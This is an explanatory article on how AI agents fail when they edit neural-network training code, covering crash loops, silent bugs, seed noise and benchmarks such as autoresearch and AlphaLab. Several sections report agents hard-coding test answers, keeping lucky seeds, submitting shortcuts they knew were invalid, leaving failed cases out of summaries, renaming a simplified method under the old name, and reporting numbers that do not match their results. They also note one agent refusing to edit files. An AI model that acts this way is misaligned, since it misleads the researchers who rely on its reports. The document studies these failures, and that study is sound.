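# How AI agents fail honestly when they edit training code

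## What does an agent that edits a training script do, and which of its failures are honest?

An AI agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and acts on the results without a person approving each step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions, memory and time limit. Researchers now use such agents to improve a training script, the program that defines a neural network and trains it. The agent changes the script, runs it, checks how well the resulting network performs and decides what to change next, and it may repeat this cycle a hundred times in a night.

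Some failures are cheating, where the agent gets a good score without producing a better network. Many others are honest mistakes that a human engineer would recognize, such as repeating a fix that does not work, mistaking a lucky result for progress, or giving up with hours left. The two kinds need different remedies. For example, locking the scoring code prevents some cheating but does not help an agent that cannot get past a crash.

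### The keep-or-revert loop

The best-known setup of this kind, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), came out in March 2026 and is built around three files. The agent may not change prepare.py, which holds the data preparation and evaluation code. It may change anything in train.py, which holds the network, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights) and the training loop. A person writes plain-English instructions in program.md. The network in train.py is a small language model, separate from the agent. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) also notes that the agent is tuning a much weaker model rather than itself, and puts the code at 630 lines.

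Each run, or execution of the training script, trains for exactly five minutes on a single GPU, not counting start-up, which allows about twelve runs an hour. The fixed time also makes comparisons between edits fair. An agent can double the size of the network, but the bigger network will complete fewer training steps in five minutes and has to make up for that. The drawback is that scores from different machines can't be compared.

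The agent starts by running the untouched script to get a baseline. From then on, according to the walkthrough *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, it edits, runs, records the result and keeps the edit only if the score improved. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, adapted the instructions for a benchmark of their own, which plants shortcuts in small data-modeling tasks to see whether agents take them. They printed their version in full, and it fills in the details of one cycle:

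1. The agent checks which version of the code it is on. Git, a version-control program, stores every saved version (a "commit") under a short code.
2. It edits the script to try an idea and commits the edit.
3. It runs the script and sends all the output to a log file. Printed straight to the agent, that output would flood its context, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once.
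4. It reads the score. If there is no score, the run crashed, and the agent reads the last 50 lines of the log and attempts a fix. After a few failed attempts it should give up on the idea.
5. It adds a line to a results table with the version code, the score, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description.
6. If the score beats the best so far, the edit stays. If it is equal or worse, the agent resets the code to where it stood before.

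Git does not track the results table, so undoing an edit leaves the record of it in place. The instructions also forbid the agent to stop and ask whether to continue. If it runs out of ideas, it must think harder, and the loop runs until a person interrupts it. All of this is text in a prompt. In Prasad and colleagues' version, no software enforces the cycle, so the session continues even if the agent skips a step or carries it out badly.

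### What the score measures

A run begins with a network whose weights are random numbers. The script shows it batches of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, called the loss. The loss for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. If the network gave that token a 6% chance, the loss is about 2.8 nats. Validation loss is the average loss per token over text that the network did not train on, which in Autoresearch is about 21 million tokens.

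Loss per token is an awkward yardstick, because it depends on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, does the cutting. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but there are fewer of them. Bits per byte removes the dependence by dividing the total loss by the amount of underlying text. The documentation page *Loss evaluation*, for the project that autoresearch takes its training code from, gives the formula:

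$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{total bytes of text}}$$

Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits, so a validation loss of 2.80 nats per token is 4.04 bits per token. A token covers roughly four bytes of text at the compression rate in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, which makes the score 4.04 / 4, or 1.01 bits per byte. A second network whose tokens average three bytes could have a much lower loss of 2.10 nats per token and still get the same score, because 2.10 / 0.693 / 3 is also 1.01.

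The score also depends on the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the starting values of some of the weights and the order of the training data, while the data, settings and number of steps stayed the same. Runs that differ only in the seed still end with different scores, and their spread shows how much the score can vary when nothing of substance has changed. The paper compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) calls the spread seed noise, and its framework credits an improvement only when it exceeds that noise. Autoresearch has no such check. Its loop compares one run with one earlier run and counts any drop in the score as an improvement.

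### Two larger testbeds

Comparing agents takes more control than running autoresearch overnight, which anyone with a suitable GPU can do. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser et al., 2026) tested seven agents on seven training tasks, from character-level language modeling to time-series forecasting. Each agent attempted each task five times, for 245 sessions in all. A session lasted 40 to 120 minutes on one GPU, depending on the task, and the agent decided how to divide that time. The agent received a locked evaluation file and a working baseline script, wrote its own variants of the script, and saved the trained networks. The harness then scored those networks outside the agent's workspace.

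*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among several agents and limits each session to 50 experiments. A planner called the Strategist proposes experiments. Workers write the code, run it on a GPU cluster and analyze the results, and they try at most twice to repair a failed experiment. Workers never communicate directly, but they share what they learn through a written playbook, which the Strategist revises during the session.

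### Where five honest failures arise

Follow an edit around the loop and an agent can go wrong at almost every step without any intention to cheat.

An agent can lose track of earlier experiments when choosing what to try next. It might double the batch size on its twelfth run, discard the change, and try it again on its sixtieth because the first attempt has dropped out of its context. The results table has a line about the first attempt, but this helps only if the agent reads it, and a phrase like "bigger batch" may not be detailed enough.

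An agent can introduce a silent failure when it edits the script. Suppose it adds dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, but passes the setting to code that ignores it. The run finishes normally, and the results table shows that dropout made no difference, even though the agent never tested it.

If the run crashes, the agent can get stuck in a debugging loop, repeatedly failing to fix the same error. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes an agent building a model to predict rainfall. Its first draft passed an outdated setting to a software library, which raised a TypeError, Python's error for a wrong kind of argument. Error-handling code in the draft suppressed the error message. The agent then wrote nearly the same program 72 more times and hit the same error each time.

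An agent can accept a false improvement when it compares scores. If the best score so far is 0.9980 (lower is better) and a new edit gets 0.9970, the agent keeps the edit, even though the old script might have scored 0.9965 with a different seed.

The last of the five failures is premature stopping, in which the agent should begin another cycle but doesn't. For example, an agent with eight hours of GPU time writes its final summary after three hours, with promising ideas still untried. The instruction never to stop is evidently meant to prevent this.

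### The line between honest failure and gaming

A failure is honest if the agent pursued the goal it was set and fell short, however much compute it wasted. If the agent instead exploited a flaw in the scoring, that is gaming, usually called reward hacking.

Prasad and colleagues instead define reward hacking, in their judging instructions, as any submitted solution that scores well on the visible test but misses the intended objective, whether through deliberate exploitation or through "ordinary optimization" toward a badly chosen target. This definition lets a researcher look for reward hacking by comparing the visible score with a score on data the agent never saw, without having to guess what the agent was trying to do. But it can put an agent misled by seed noise in the same class as one that copied the answers, even though repeat runs would have prevented only the first failure.

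Three cases show how the narrower test works.

Suppose an agent writes its own evaluation code and forgets to divide by ln 2, the step that converts nats to bits. A network that scored 1.01 bits per byte now appears to score 0.70, a 31% improvement, although the network hasn't changed. This is an honest failure, because the agent was trying to measure the right thing. Hogan and colleagues saw a real mistake of this type. A small model, GPT-5.1-mini, could not get the conversion from nats to bits per byte right and produced values from zero to infinity. It diagnosed the problem in its own playbook, which an agent exploiting the error would be unlikely to do. If it had noticed a missing division and kept the better score, the same line of code would count as gaming. Autoresearch avoids the problem by keeping the formula in the locked file.

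An agent whose script prints 0.90 as its score without measuring anything is gaming under either definition, unless it put the number in as a placeholder while debugging and forgot to remove it. Locking the evaluation code does not prevent every version of this trick. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) ran a similar loop on recordings of Quran recitation. The agents could not alter the metric, so the only exploit left was to memorize answers to the visible test. One agent hard-coded answers in all three of its runs, and the other never did.

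Trying seeds until one scores well is harder to classify as honest or gaming. It has happened in autoresearch, where the last improvement on the project's published chart was labeled "random seed 42 -> 137", as a commenter pointed out in simonpure's Hacker News thread about the project. A lucky seed can produce a network with a lower validation loss, so someone who wants only that one network can reasonably train several and keep the best. But autoresearch is a search for better training code, and a lucky seed doesn't improve the code. An agent that understands this and keeps trying seeds is exploiting the rule that one better run is proof enough, which is gaming even if it labels the edit openly. An agent that changes the seed once, in a file where its instructions permit any change, may have mistaken the seed for another setting to tune, which would be a statistical error.

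Agents may do little gaming in this loop. Prasad and colleagues ran the original autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating. They then told the agents that funding depended on the results, cut the compute and set unattainable targets, and still found no clear case. They credit the clear instructions and compulsory record-keeping, and suspect that an open-ended task offers so many small legitimate changes that an agent has little need to cheat. The trials were preliminary and had few repeats, so they cannot rule out rare cases.

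### Why logs often leave the aim uncertain

To judge whether a failure was honest, a reader of the logs has to work out what the agent was trying to do. The results table gives a phrase for each run, and the version history shows what changed in the code but not why. Any reasons the agent wrote down are somewhere in a transcript that may cover a hundred runs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, study this problem in software projects, where the evidence for a single decision can be scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

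Passing tests do not settle the matter either. For part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues planted five changes in each code repository. Each change contradicted the documentation, but the existing tests still passed. One example replaces exact matching of answers with a looser measure of similarity in meaning, which changes what the score measures. An agent might write the same code to inflate its results or because it sincerely thought exact matching was too strict.

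An agent's own words sometimes show whether its failure was honest. Prasad and colleagues took the BAITBENCH runs that both of their judges had marked as reward hacking and had another model look for signs that the agent knew about the shortcut. Six of the seven agents showed such awareness in at least 88% of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in 35% of its runs, but submitted the solution anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1% of its runs, and in 78% it described the shortcut as a successful strategy. The seventh agent, Kimi K2.5, gave no sign of awareness in 47% of its 34 runs. Those runs cannot be classified from their logs, because an agent that never noticed the shortcut leaves the same record as one that noticed it but didn't mention it.

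## Do agents still get stuck on shape errors, memory errors and other crashes?

Agents still write training code that crashes, but the stronger ones now usually repair it. When Kampa and colleagues tested seven agents in April 2026, six of the 245 sessions ended without a valid score, and only two of those six failed because the agent couldn't fix a crash. Small models get stuck much more often. Crash rates also vary widely with the task and the installed software, so they are a poor measure of a model's skill on their own.

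### What makes a training script crash

A tensor is a block of numbers arranged along one or more dimensions, and its shape is its length along each dimension. A shape error occurs when an operation receives tensors with incompatible shapes. For example, the best language model in Hogan and colleagues' AlphaLab experiments represents each token as 752 numbers and divides them among eight attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Each head gets 94 numbers. If an agent changes only the number of heads, from eight to twelve, the script crashes because 752 is not divisible by 12.

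A memory error means the script needed more memory than the GPU had left. People often run into both shape errors and memory errors. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted the problems that users of open-source language models had reported. The most common crash, with 86 reports, came from a tensor with the wrong shape, number format or values. Memory problems came second with 79 reports, and in 54 of those the GPU had run out of memory.

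Compiler failures are more obscure. Most training scripts use PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and its torch.compile feature translates a network's Python code into faster GPU code. Some code that runs correctly in ordinary Python fails once compiled. Five of GPT-5.2's AlphaLab experiments failed this way. Its scripts built a table of token positions the first time they needed one and kept it for later, but the compiled code reused the same memory and overwrote the table. AlphaLab's shared playbook eventually included advice to build the table in advance and turn off the feature that reused the memory.

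Agents make outdated library calls because a language model learns a library from code written before its training ended, and it may keep using the old commands after the library has changed. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, calls this "training-memory inertia". Hogan and colleagues attribute crashes in several of GPT-5.2's scripts to version 2.9.1 of PyTorch. One script passed a setting named `verbose` that PyTorch no longer accepts. Another used `total_mem`, which they list as a removed attribute, although the model may have got the name wrong, since PyTorch reports a GPU's capacity as `total_memory`. AlphaLab gave the agents web search, so they could have looked these up. But in a typical GPT-5.2 session, searches made up about 8% of tool calls, and most came before the experiments began.

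### Why the easy cure for a memory error changes the experiment

A language model's output contains a score for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. Take a batch of 64 texts, each 2,048 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. If the script stores each score as a 32-bit number, which occupies four bytes, the output tensor needs

$$64 \times 2{,}048 \times 50{,}304 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 26.4 \text{ billion bytes,}$$

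or about 26 GB. Training also requires the gradient, which records how the loss would change with each score, and that takes another 26 GB. On an 80 GB GPU, this leaves about 27 GB for the weights, the optimizer's data and the intermediate results of every layer.

Halving the batch to 32 texts halves both tensors and may well stop the crash, but it also changes the experiment. The optimizer adjusts the weights once per batch, using the average gradient over that batch. An average over 32 texts is noisier than one over 64, so a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that suited the larger batch may now be too high. In a run of fixed length, the script also makes up to twice as many adjustments. An agent that halves the batch to make room for a wider network has therefore tested two changes at once, but it may report only the wider network in the results table.

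Gradient accumulation avoids this by keeping the batch at 64 while holding only 32 texts in memory at a time. The script computes the average gradient for the first 32 texts and stores it, does the same for the other 32, and only then adjusts the weights, using

$$g_{64} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_{\text{first 32}} + g_{\text{last 32}}\right).$$

The result equals the gradient for the full batch, apart from rounding, if every text has the same number of tokens and no layer computes statistics across the batch. A script that adds the two gradients without halving them gets a total twice as large as it should be. Accumulation can be slower than processing one large batch, so a five-minute run may still complete fewer adjustments.

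Agents know how to use gradient accumulation to fix memory errors. In AlphaLab's traffic-forecasting task, a batch of 128 exceeded the GPU's memory when the network took the past 672 hours of data as input. The agent assigned to the repair read the error log, cut the batch to 32 and added gradient accumulation.

### How a debugging loop forms

Python stops at the first error, so an agent often discovers errors one at a time. For example, an agent might widen a network from 512 to 768 numbers per token. The first run crashes because the output layer still expects 512. The agent fixes that layer, and the second run crashes on another layer with the old width. After it fixes that one too, the shapes match, but the larger network runs out of memory. It halves the batch size, and the script crashes again because the old batch size, 64, is hardcoded in the data-loading code.

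Each of these repairs was correct, and the script might need one more or ten more before it works. AlphaLab's limit of two repairs would end the attempt at the third crash. A higher limit would save this experiment, but it would also let an agent spend longer on code that is beyond repair.

Failed attempts also fill the agent's context with broken scripts and error reports, which can crowd out the instructions and earlier diagnoses. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that brought back the same prohibited file operation six times over four iterations before any training run had finished. The paper attributes such repetition partly to limited context and the lack of a lasting record of failures.

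A fresh context can sometimes help a stuck agent. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an agent that had to write a train.py to predict students' learning styles from Indonesian descriptions of their study habits. Its drafts failed for fifteen actions in a row. The harness then replaced its context, and because the agent had left itself no usable notes, it reread its own files. It found a bug in how the script set aside validation data, fixed it, and had its first successful run at action 21 of a possible 30. This is one illustrative case, and the agent might have found the bug anyway with a few more attempts.

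An agent can also get stuck in a loop when it has the right fix but fails to apply it. Many harnesses have an editing tool that replaces one exact piece of text with another. If the agent gets a space or an indent wrong in the text it wants to replace, the tool changes nothing. The next run crashes with the same error, and an agent that overlooks the tool's warning may conclude that its diagnosis was wrong.

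### Small models repeat calls they have just seen fail

When a command fails, the harness normally adds the command and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The main test used a simulated office where models called tools for tasks such as searching contacts and writing files.

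Gumaan prepared situations in which a particular call would fail, and used the same failing calls for every model. The experiment then compared the model's probability of writing that exact call before the attempt and after the harness had recorded the failure. The difference is the "corrective gain":

$$G = \log p(\text{failed call} \mid \text{before}) - \log p(\text{failed call} \mid \text{after})$$

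G is positive when the error message makes the failed call less likely, as intended. On average, G was negative for all six models. Recording the failure raised the log-probability of the failed call by about 1.03 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of each token by about 2.8.

| Model | Parameters | Probability of the failed call among four options, before → after | Exact repeats after the failure |
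|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 14% → 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 12% → 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 1% → 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 1% → 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 1% → 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 5% → 48% | 27% |

The last column shows how often the model's most likely output was the failed call, word for word. The average is 19%, but almost all of it comes from the SmolLM2 family.

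The cause seems to be copying. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not show whether the call had worked, 83% of the effect remained, so most of the harm came from having the text of the call in the context. Neither a longer, more helpful error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely.

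The effect also appeared in a second test, where three of the models had to repair short Python functions and saw real error reports from Python.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 office tasks. Exact repeats of an earlier failure made up 31% of its failed actions. Deleting each failed attempt from the context raised that share to 80%, because the model always chose its most likely output and the deletion put it back in the situation that had produced the mistake. When the harness blocked exact repeats, they fell to 8%, but the model still solved only 42% of the tasks. In one task where it had written the same bad call five times, it responded to the block by keeping the call and adding fragments of the error message as an extra argument.

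Larger models within a family were less prone to this. In the SmolLM2 family, the increase per token fell from 1.21 nats in the smallest model to 0.93 and then 0.71 in the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against treating it as a threshold. So the experiment can't show whether the much larger models that now edit training scripts have this tendency at all.

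### Larger models mostly escape editing loops

MLAgentBench, which Huang and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of agents on machine-learning work, with 13 tasks in which an agent edits code to improve on a baseline. The paper lists long-term planning and hallucination (confidently stating false things) among the main obstacles for agents at the time.

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, used MLAgentBench and two other sets of tasks, one based on autoresearch. They further trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on recorded sessions in which GPT-5 worked on machine-learning problems. They also sorted the agents' final failures into six classes.

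The untrained Qwen3 models mostly failed by getting stuck in editing loops, making ineffective changes until they ran out of turns. After the extra training, they got out of these loops and tried other approaches, and their most common failure became submitting results in the wrong format. GPT-4o and GPT-5 also avoided editing loops. They often failed by producing a working solution that scored below the baseline, and only a small share of the failures were unrepaired crashes.

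On the 13 tasks of MLGym, another of the benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid result in 21 of 39 runs before training and 38 of 39 after. Not every invalid run was a crash or a loop, but a model of that size evidently can learn to complete these tasks more reliably. The training did not help equally on every benchmark. On MLAgentBench, the 4-billion-parameter model scored zero with all three random seeds before training and reached only 0.10 on a normalized scale after.

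GPT-5 did not always get code to run either. Cai and colleagues had it write the practice tasks, including starter code and scoring scripts, and repair any that crashed. Of 914 candidates, 359 still had no working environment or valid configuration after repeated debugging. The procedure sometimes gave GPT-5 the error log to repair the code and sometimes had it start again from scratch. Mixing the two produced more working tasks than always repairing, which tended to keep GPT-5 on a flawed design, or always restarting, which threw away useful progress. Building a whole environment is harder than editing a working train.py, so this 39% failure rate is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 would get stuck in autoresearch.

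### AlphaLab's crash rates

Hogan and colleagues give the clearest figures for language-model training. Each experiment trained a network with fewer than 100 million parameters for 20 minutes. GPT-5.2 got no valid score in 17 of 45 experiments (38%), while Claude Opus 4.6 got none in 1 of 37 (3%). Hogan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's failures largely to torch.compile and bugs in the shared scoring code.

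The comparison is less lopsided than it looks. Twelve of GPT-5.2's 17 failures were cancelled experiments, and the other five ended with scores so bad that training must have gone wrong. Opus 4.6 had 14 cancelled experiments out of 50, but most of them are missing from its total of 37. AlphaLab's planner can cancel an experiment because it looks unpromising, so a cancellation need not mean a crash. The gap depends heavily on how one counts them:

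| Cancelled experiments | GPT-5.2 without a valid score | Opus 4.6 without a valid score |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 17 of 45 (38%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| Counted for both | 17 of 45 (38%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| Left out for both | 5 of 33 (15%) | at most 1 of 37 (3%) |

Opus 4.6 does better each time, but the factor varies from 1.4 to 14. GPT-5.2 also ran with low reasoning effort in most of the experiments, which may have made its code worse.

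Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved a good final result despite a high failure rate. Of its 76 language-model experiments, 49 either crashed at startup or produced a uselessly bad score. Its best network reached 0.869 bits per byte, clearly better than GPT-5.2's 0.970.

### Two crashes that defeated Qwen

In Kampa and colleagues' benchmark, an agent could crash many times in a session and still finish with a valid score. The count of six failures therefore measures how often agents failed to recover, which is closer to being stuck than AlphaLab's rate per experiment. In three of the six, the agent trained a network but saved it in a form that the scoring program could not load. In a fourth, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to edit the files. The other two were crashes, both with Qwen 3.6+.

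The first came in a 40-minute language-modeling session. Qwen had wrapped its network in torch.compile, and the compiler crashed in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes the gradients. Every script Qwen launched had the same problem. Qwen correctly decided to remove the line that called the compiler, but the editing tool rejected the change because the spaces in the edit did not match those in the file. Qwen tried repeatedly and got the same result. The session ended with no saved network, although removing that line might have been enough to get training started.

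In the second case, Qwen had 80 minutes to train a network to label every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to. Training scripts for images often vary brightness and color at random so that the network learns to cope with different lighting. Qwen's script did this to both the photographs and the masks, the images that hold the correct label for each pixel. The image library could not brighten masks in that format, so the script stopped with the message "image has wrong mode". The crash prevented training on scrambled labels, which brightening the masks would have produced. Qwen found the cause and wrote three new scripts that altered only the photographs, but none of them finished training before time ran out.

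Only the first case was a debugging loop. In the second, Qwen correctly diagnosed the bug but fixed it too late. An earlier test on a few images could have prevented the delay.

### Does a crash rate measure the model or its software?

The same model can crash at very different rates on different tasks. In AlphaLab, GPT-5.2's failure rate was below 5% on traffic forecasting, 38% on language-model training and 55% on electricity forecasting. Hogan and colleagues attribute the low rate on traffic to the simplicity of forecasting models, although electricity forecasting is similar work. They attribute the 55% mainly to changes in PyTorch 2.9.1 that affected several other libraries.

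AlphaLab's Supervisor, an agent that steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments fail, added notes on three of these library changes to the instructions for electricity forecasting. Later experiments avoided the errors those changes had caused, but memory errors and faulty imports kept the overall failure rate at 55%.

A short note had a much larger effect in another AlphaLab task, writing fast GPU programs. More than 45% of the first 15 experiments failed because the agents had assumed the wrong way of passing inputs to their programs. After the Supervisor wrote down the correct way, the failure rate fell below 10% within three experiments, with no change to the model.

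The final rate can also count one mistake as many separate failures. Late in GPT-5.2's language-model session, an agent repairing an experiment wrongly indented a line in the scoring code that all the experiments shared, and every later experiment failed at launch. The Supervisor found and corrected the line, but by then the session had used up its experiments.

The choice of model still matters. Opus 4.6 started with the same version of PyTorch and the same scoring code, yet had fewer failures on language-model training. Kampa and colleagues gave all their agents the same tasks and hardware, and the only two unrepaired crashes came from one model. The harness played a part there too, since Qwen's editing tool differed from those of the Claude and GPT agents. A cleaner test would run one model on one task with an old and a new version of PyTorch, then repeat it with a second model.

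The time a crash wastes depends on how soon the agent notices it. Many of Sonnet 4.6's failed experiments stopped within ten seconds, so they used almost no GPU time. AlphaLab's agents test each script for less than a minute before sending it to the GPU cluster. The system described in *Agon* had no such check. One of its jobs crashed after five seconds, and the system waited the full five hours before it looked at the result.

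## How can a change run without an error and still be wrong?

Python stops with an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, but it does not check whether the instruction was the right one, so a training script can run to the end and print a plausible score without doing what the agent intended. In *Coding Agents doing Science... not well*, Braun describes analyzing data with an agent that treated every good number as a breakthrough and rarely doubted it. Braun suspects that training has given these models a software engineer's habits, so they count a run without error messages as a success.

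Silent failures in training code fall into four kinds:

1. The code computes something other than what the agent meant.
2. The network trains as intended, but its score is wrong or missing.
3. The agent replaces the method it was testing with a simpler one, and the results keep the old name.
4. The file that runs differs from the file the agent wrote.

It helps to distinguish the ways a change can run without an error and still be wrong, because they need different checks. For example, a test that exposes a wrong formula will not reveal that a different file ran than the one the agent edited.

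### A subtraction that teaches a network to predict the average

Suppose an agent is training a network to forecast electricity demand. For a batch of N examples, the network returns predictions as a table of shape (N, 1), with N rows and one column. The targets, or correct answers, are a list of N numbers, with shape (N). The script subtracts the targets from the predictions, squares the differences and averages them to get the loss.

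The agent expects N differences, one per example. But PyTorch follows a rule called broadcasting, which stretches tensors of different shapes until they fit. It treats the list of targets as a row, repeats the row downward and the column of predictions sideways, and returns an N by N table that compares every prediction with every target. If $p_i$ is the prediction for example $i$, $y_j$ is the target for example $j$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average target, the loss becomes

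$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(p_i - y_j)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - \bar{y})^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(y_j - \bar{y})^2 .$$

The last term is the variance of the targets, which the network cannot change. The other term is smallest when every prediction equals the average target, so training pushes the network to predict that average for every input.

For three examples with targets 1, 2 and 3, perfect predictions should have a loss of 0, but the faulty code gives them 12/9, or about 1.33. A network that predicts 2 every time gets 6/9, or about 0.67, so the faulty code scores it better than a perfect network.

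The loss curve can still look excellent. If the targets average 200 with a standard deviation of 50, an untrained network that outputs values near zero starts with a loss of about 200² + 50², or 42,500. Once it learns to output 200 every time, the loss is 50², or 2,500, a fall of 94%. If the script uses the same line for validation, the validation loss falls too. No change to the network can get the loss below 2,500, so the agent may conclude that none of its ideas help.

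PyTorch's built-in squared-error function prints a warning when predictions and targets have different shapes but still computes the loss, while a hand-written subtraction prints no warning. In autoresearch, the agent could miss even the printed warning, because it reads little of the log unless a run crashes. Language-model scripts mostly avoid this bug because their usual loss function rejects mismatched shapes. It mainly affects forecasting and other tasks where the network predicts a quantity.

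In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript, and found two other bugs that made the code compute the wrong thing. One project involved a world model, a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an action. The script was supposed to pass on the rewards the system earned in a simple balancing game, but it passed zeros instead. So the critic, the part that learns how promising a situation is, had nothing to learn from, while other parts kept training.

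The same script contained a stray `.detach()`, which stops PyTorch from computing gradients through a value. It disconnected the world model from a new loss function, which was the one thing the project was meant to test. Some gradients exploded, plots showed zeros, and the baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks, but the agents went ahead with the comparison despite these signs of trouble.

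### Wrong scores for working networks

A faulty score can ruin a whole session. In Hogan and colleagues' AlphaLab, GPT-5.1-mini's broken conversion to bits per byte ruined all 33 of its language-model experiments, and the model identified the error only after it had used up its budget. It should have caught the error much sooner from its scores of zero, which would mean that the network had predicted every byte of the text with certainty.

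A correct formula can still produce a misleading ranking. AlphaLab's agents test each script briefly before the full 20-minute run, and in GPT-5.2's session the leaderboard mixed scores from both. Full runs scored about 0.98 to 1.21 bits per byte, while the short tests scored about 8.0, which is what a network scores before it has learned anything. GPT-5.2's networks read text one byte at a time, and guessing blindly among a byte's 256 possible values gives a score of log₂ 256 = 8 bits. An experiment listed with its test score therefore looked worthless, however well its full run had gone. AlphaLab's planner, the Strategist, eventually noticed and warned in the playbook that the mix could invert the rankings.

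The same mistake was harder to see in AlphaLab's traffic forecasts, where some experiments reported their error on 10 test cases instead of all 6,034. An error measured on only 10 cases can be believable but much too low. The playbook later included an instruction for agents to make their scripts check that the count was 6,034.

Two of GPT-5.2's electricity forecasting experiments had suspiciously low errors. Hogan and colleagues think the likely cause was data leakage, in which information from the period to be forecast gets into the network's inputs. AlphaLab flagged the results in its progress reports but did not automatically exclude them.

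Scores can also leave out the hard cases. Braun's agent added a 30-second time limit to a simulation without being asked, and 9 of the 20 cases hit it. The agent left this out of its summary. An average over the other 11 would cover only the cases that finish quickly, which may be the easy ones.

### Trained networks that would not load

PyTorch saves a network as a table that pairs each block of weights with a name, such as `layers.0.weight`. Compiling the network with `torch.compile` wraps it in another object, which adds the prefix `_orig_mod.` to every name. An agent that saves the wrapped network therefore saves names like `_orig_mod.layers.0.weight`.

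Kampa and colleagues' scoring program rebuilt each network without the compiler and required every name to match. In three sessions no names matched, so the program could not load networks that otherwise worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake in two sessions and Claude Opus 4.6 in one, out of their ten combined sessions on the 40-minute language-modeling task.

Opus 4.7, Qwen 3.6+ and both Kimi models also used torch.compile, but none of them made this mistake. A script can easily avoid it by saving the original network, which the wrapper keeps inside it. The mistake is also easy to detect. Running the official scoring program on the saved networks during a session, as GPT-5.5 often did, would have exposed the problem with time left to fix it.

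A scoring program that loaded weights less strictly would have hidden the error. PyTorch has a loading mode that skips any name it does not recognize. Here it would have skipped every name, and the program would have scored a network of random weights at about 6 bits per byte, the same as guessing blindly among the task's 65 characters. The agent would have had a valid but very poor score with no obvious cause.

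### When a simpler method keeps the old name

Another of Trehan and Chopra's projects was meant to combine a world model with tree search, which plans by branching through possible actions and their outcomes. The idea was to train the two together so that the planner's mistakes would also improve the world model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the code using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

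The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training loop used batches. This multiplied the work so much that the script completed less than 1% of its training steps in an hour and hit the cloud service's time limit. Claude Code treated the slow run as an error to be fixed with a different method. It replaced the tree search with actor-critic, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.

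The new script ran, but the method was still called "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search. Anyone reading the results would have credited tree search with scores produced without it. A separate agent that evaluated the output called the name a misnomer. This was an honest failure because Claude Code openly announced a "New Strategy" and argued that the script preserved the core idea of training everything together.

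Trehan and Chopra call this pattern implementation drift and list it among the main causes of failure in all three of their unsuccessful projects. In a project on cooperative card games, a model had to fit a complicated method into one file. In its notes, the model called the result a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton", a bare first version. Halving the batch size to fix a memory error is a milder case, because the agent also changes the experiment to make it run. Four projects with 2025 models can't show how common drift is, and Trehan and Chopra say they observed it informally rather than measuring it.

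Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, saw the same thing in a larger sample. They had three agents write 39 computer-science papers each, 117 in total, and compared every paper with its code and saved results. One of the three main weaknesses was that experiments lacked parts of the method the agent had planned. Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, had the lowest rate of such mismatches and also worked longest, spending 13.0 hours per paper compared with 6.8 for Codex and 4.1 for Kimi Code. This fits the idea that agents simplify to save time, but three agents provide only weak evidence for it.

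Zhang and colleagues also found that the reported numbers did not match the saved results in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They call these results fabricated, but a mismatch alone does not rule out an honest mistake, such as copying a number from an earlier run.

### A learning rate that changed between saving and running

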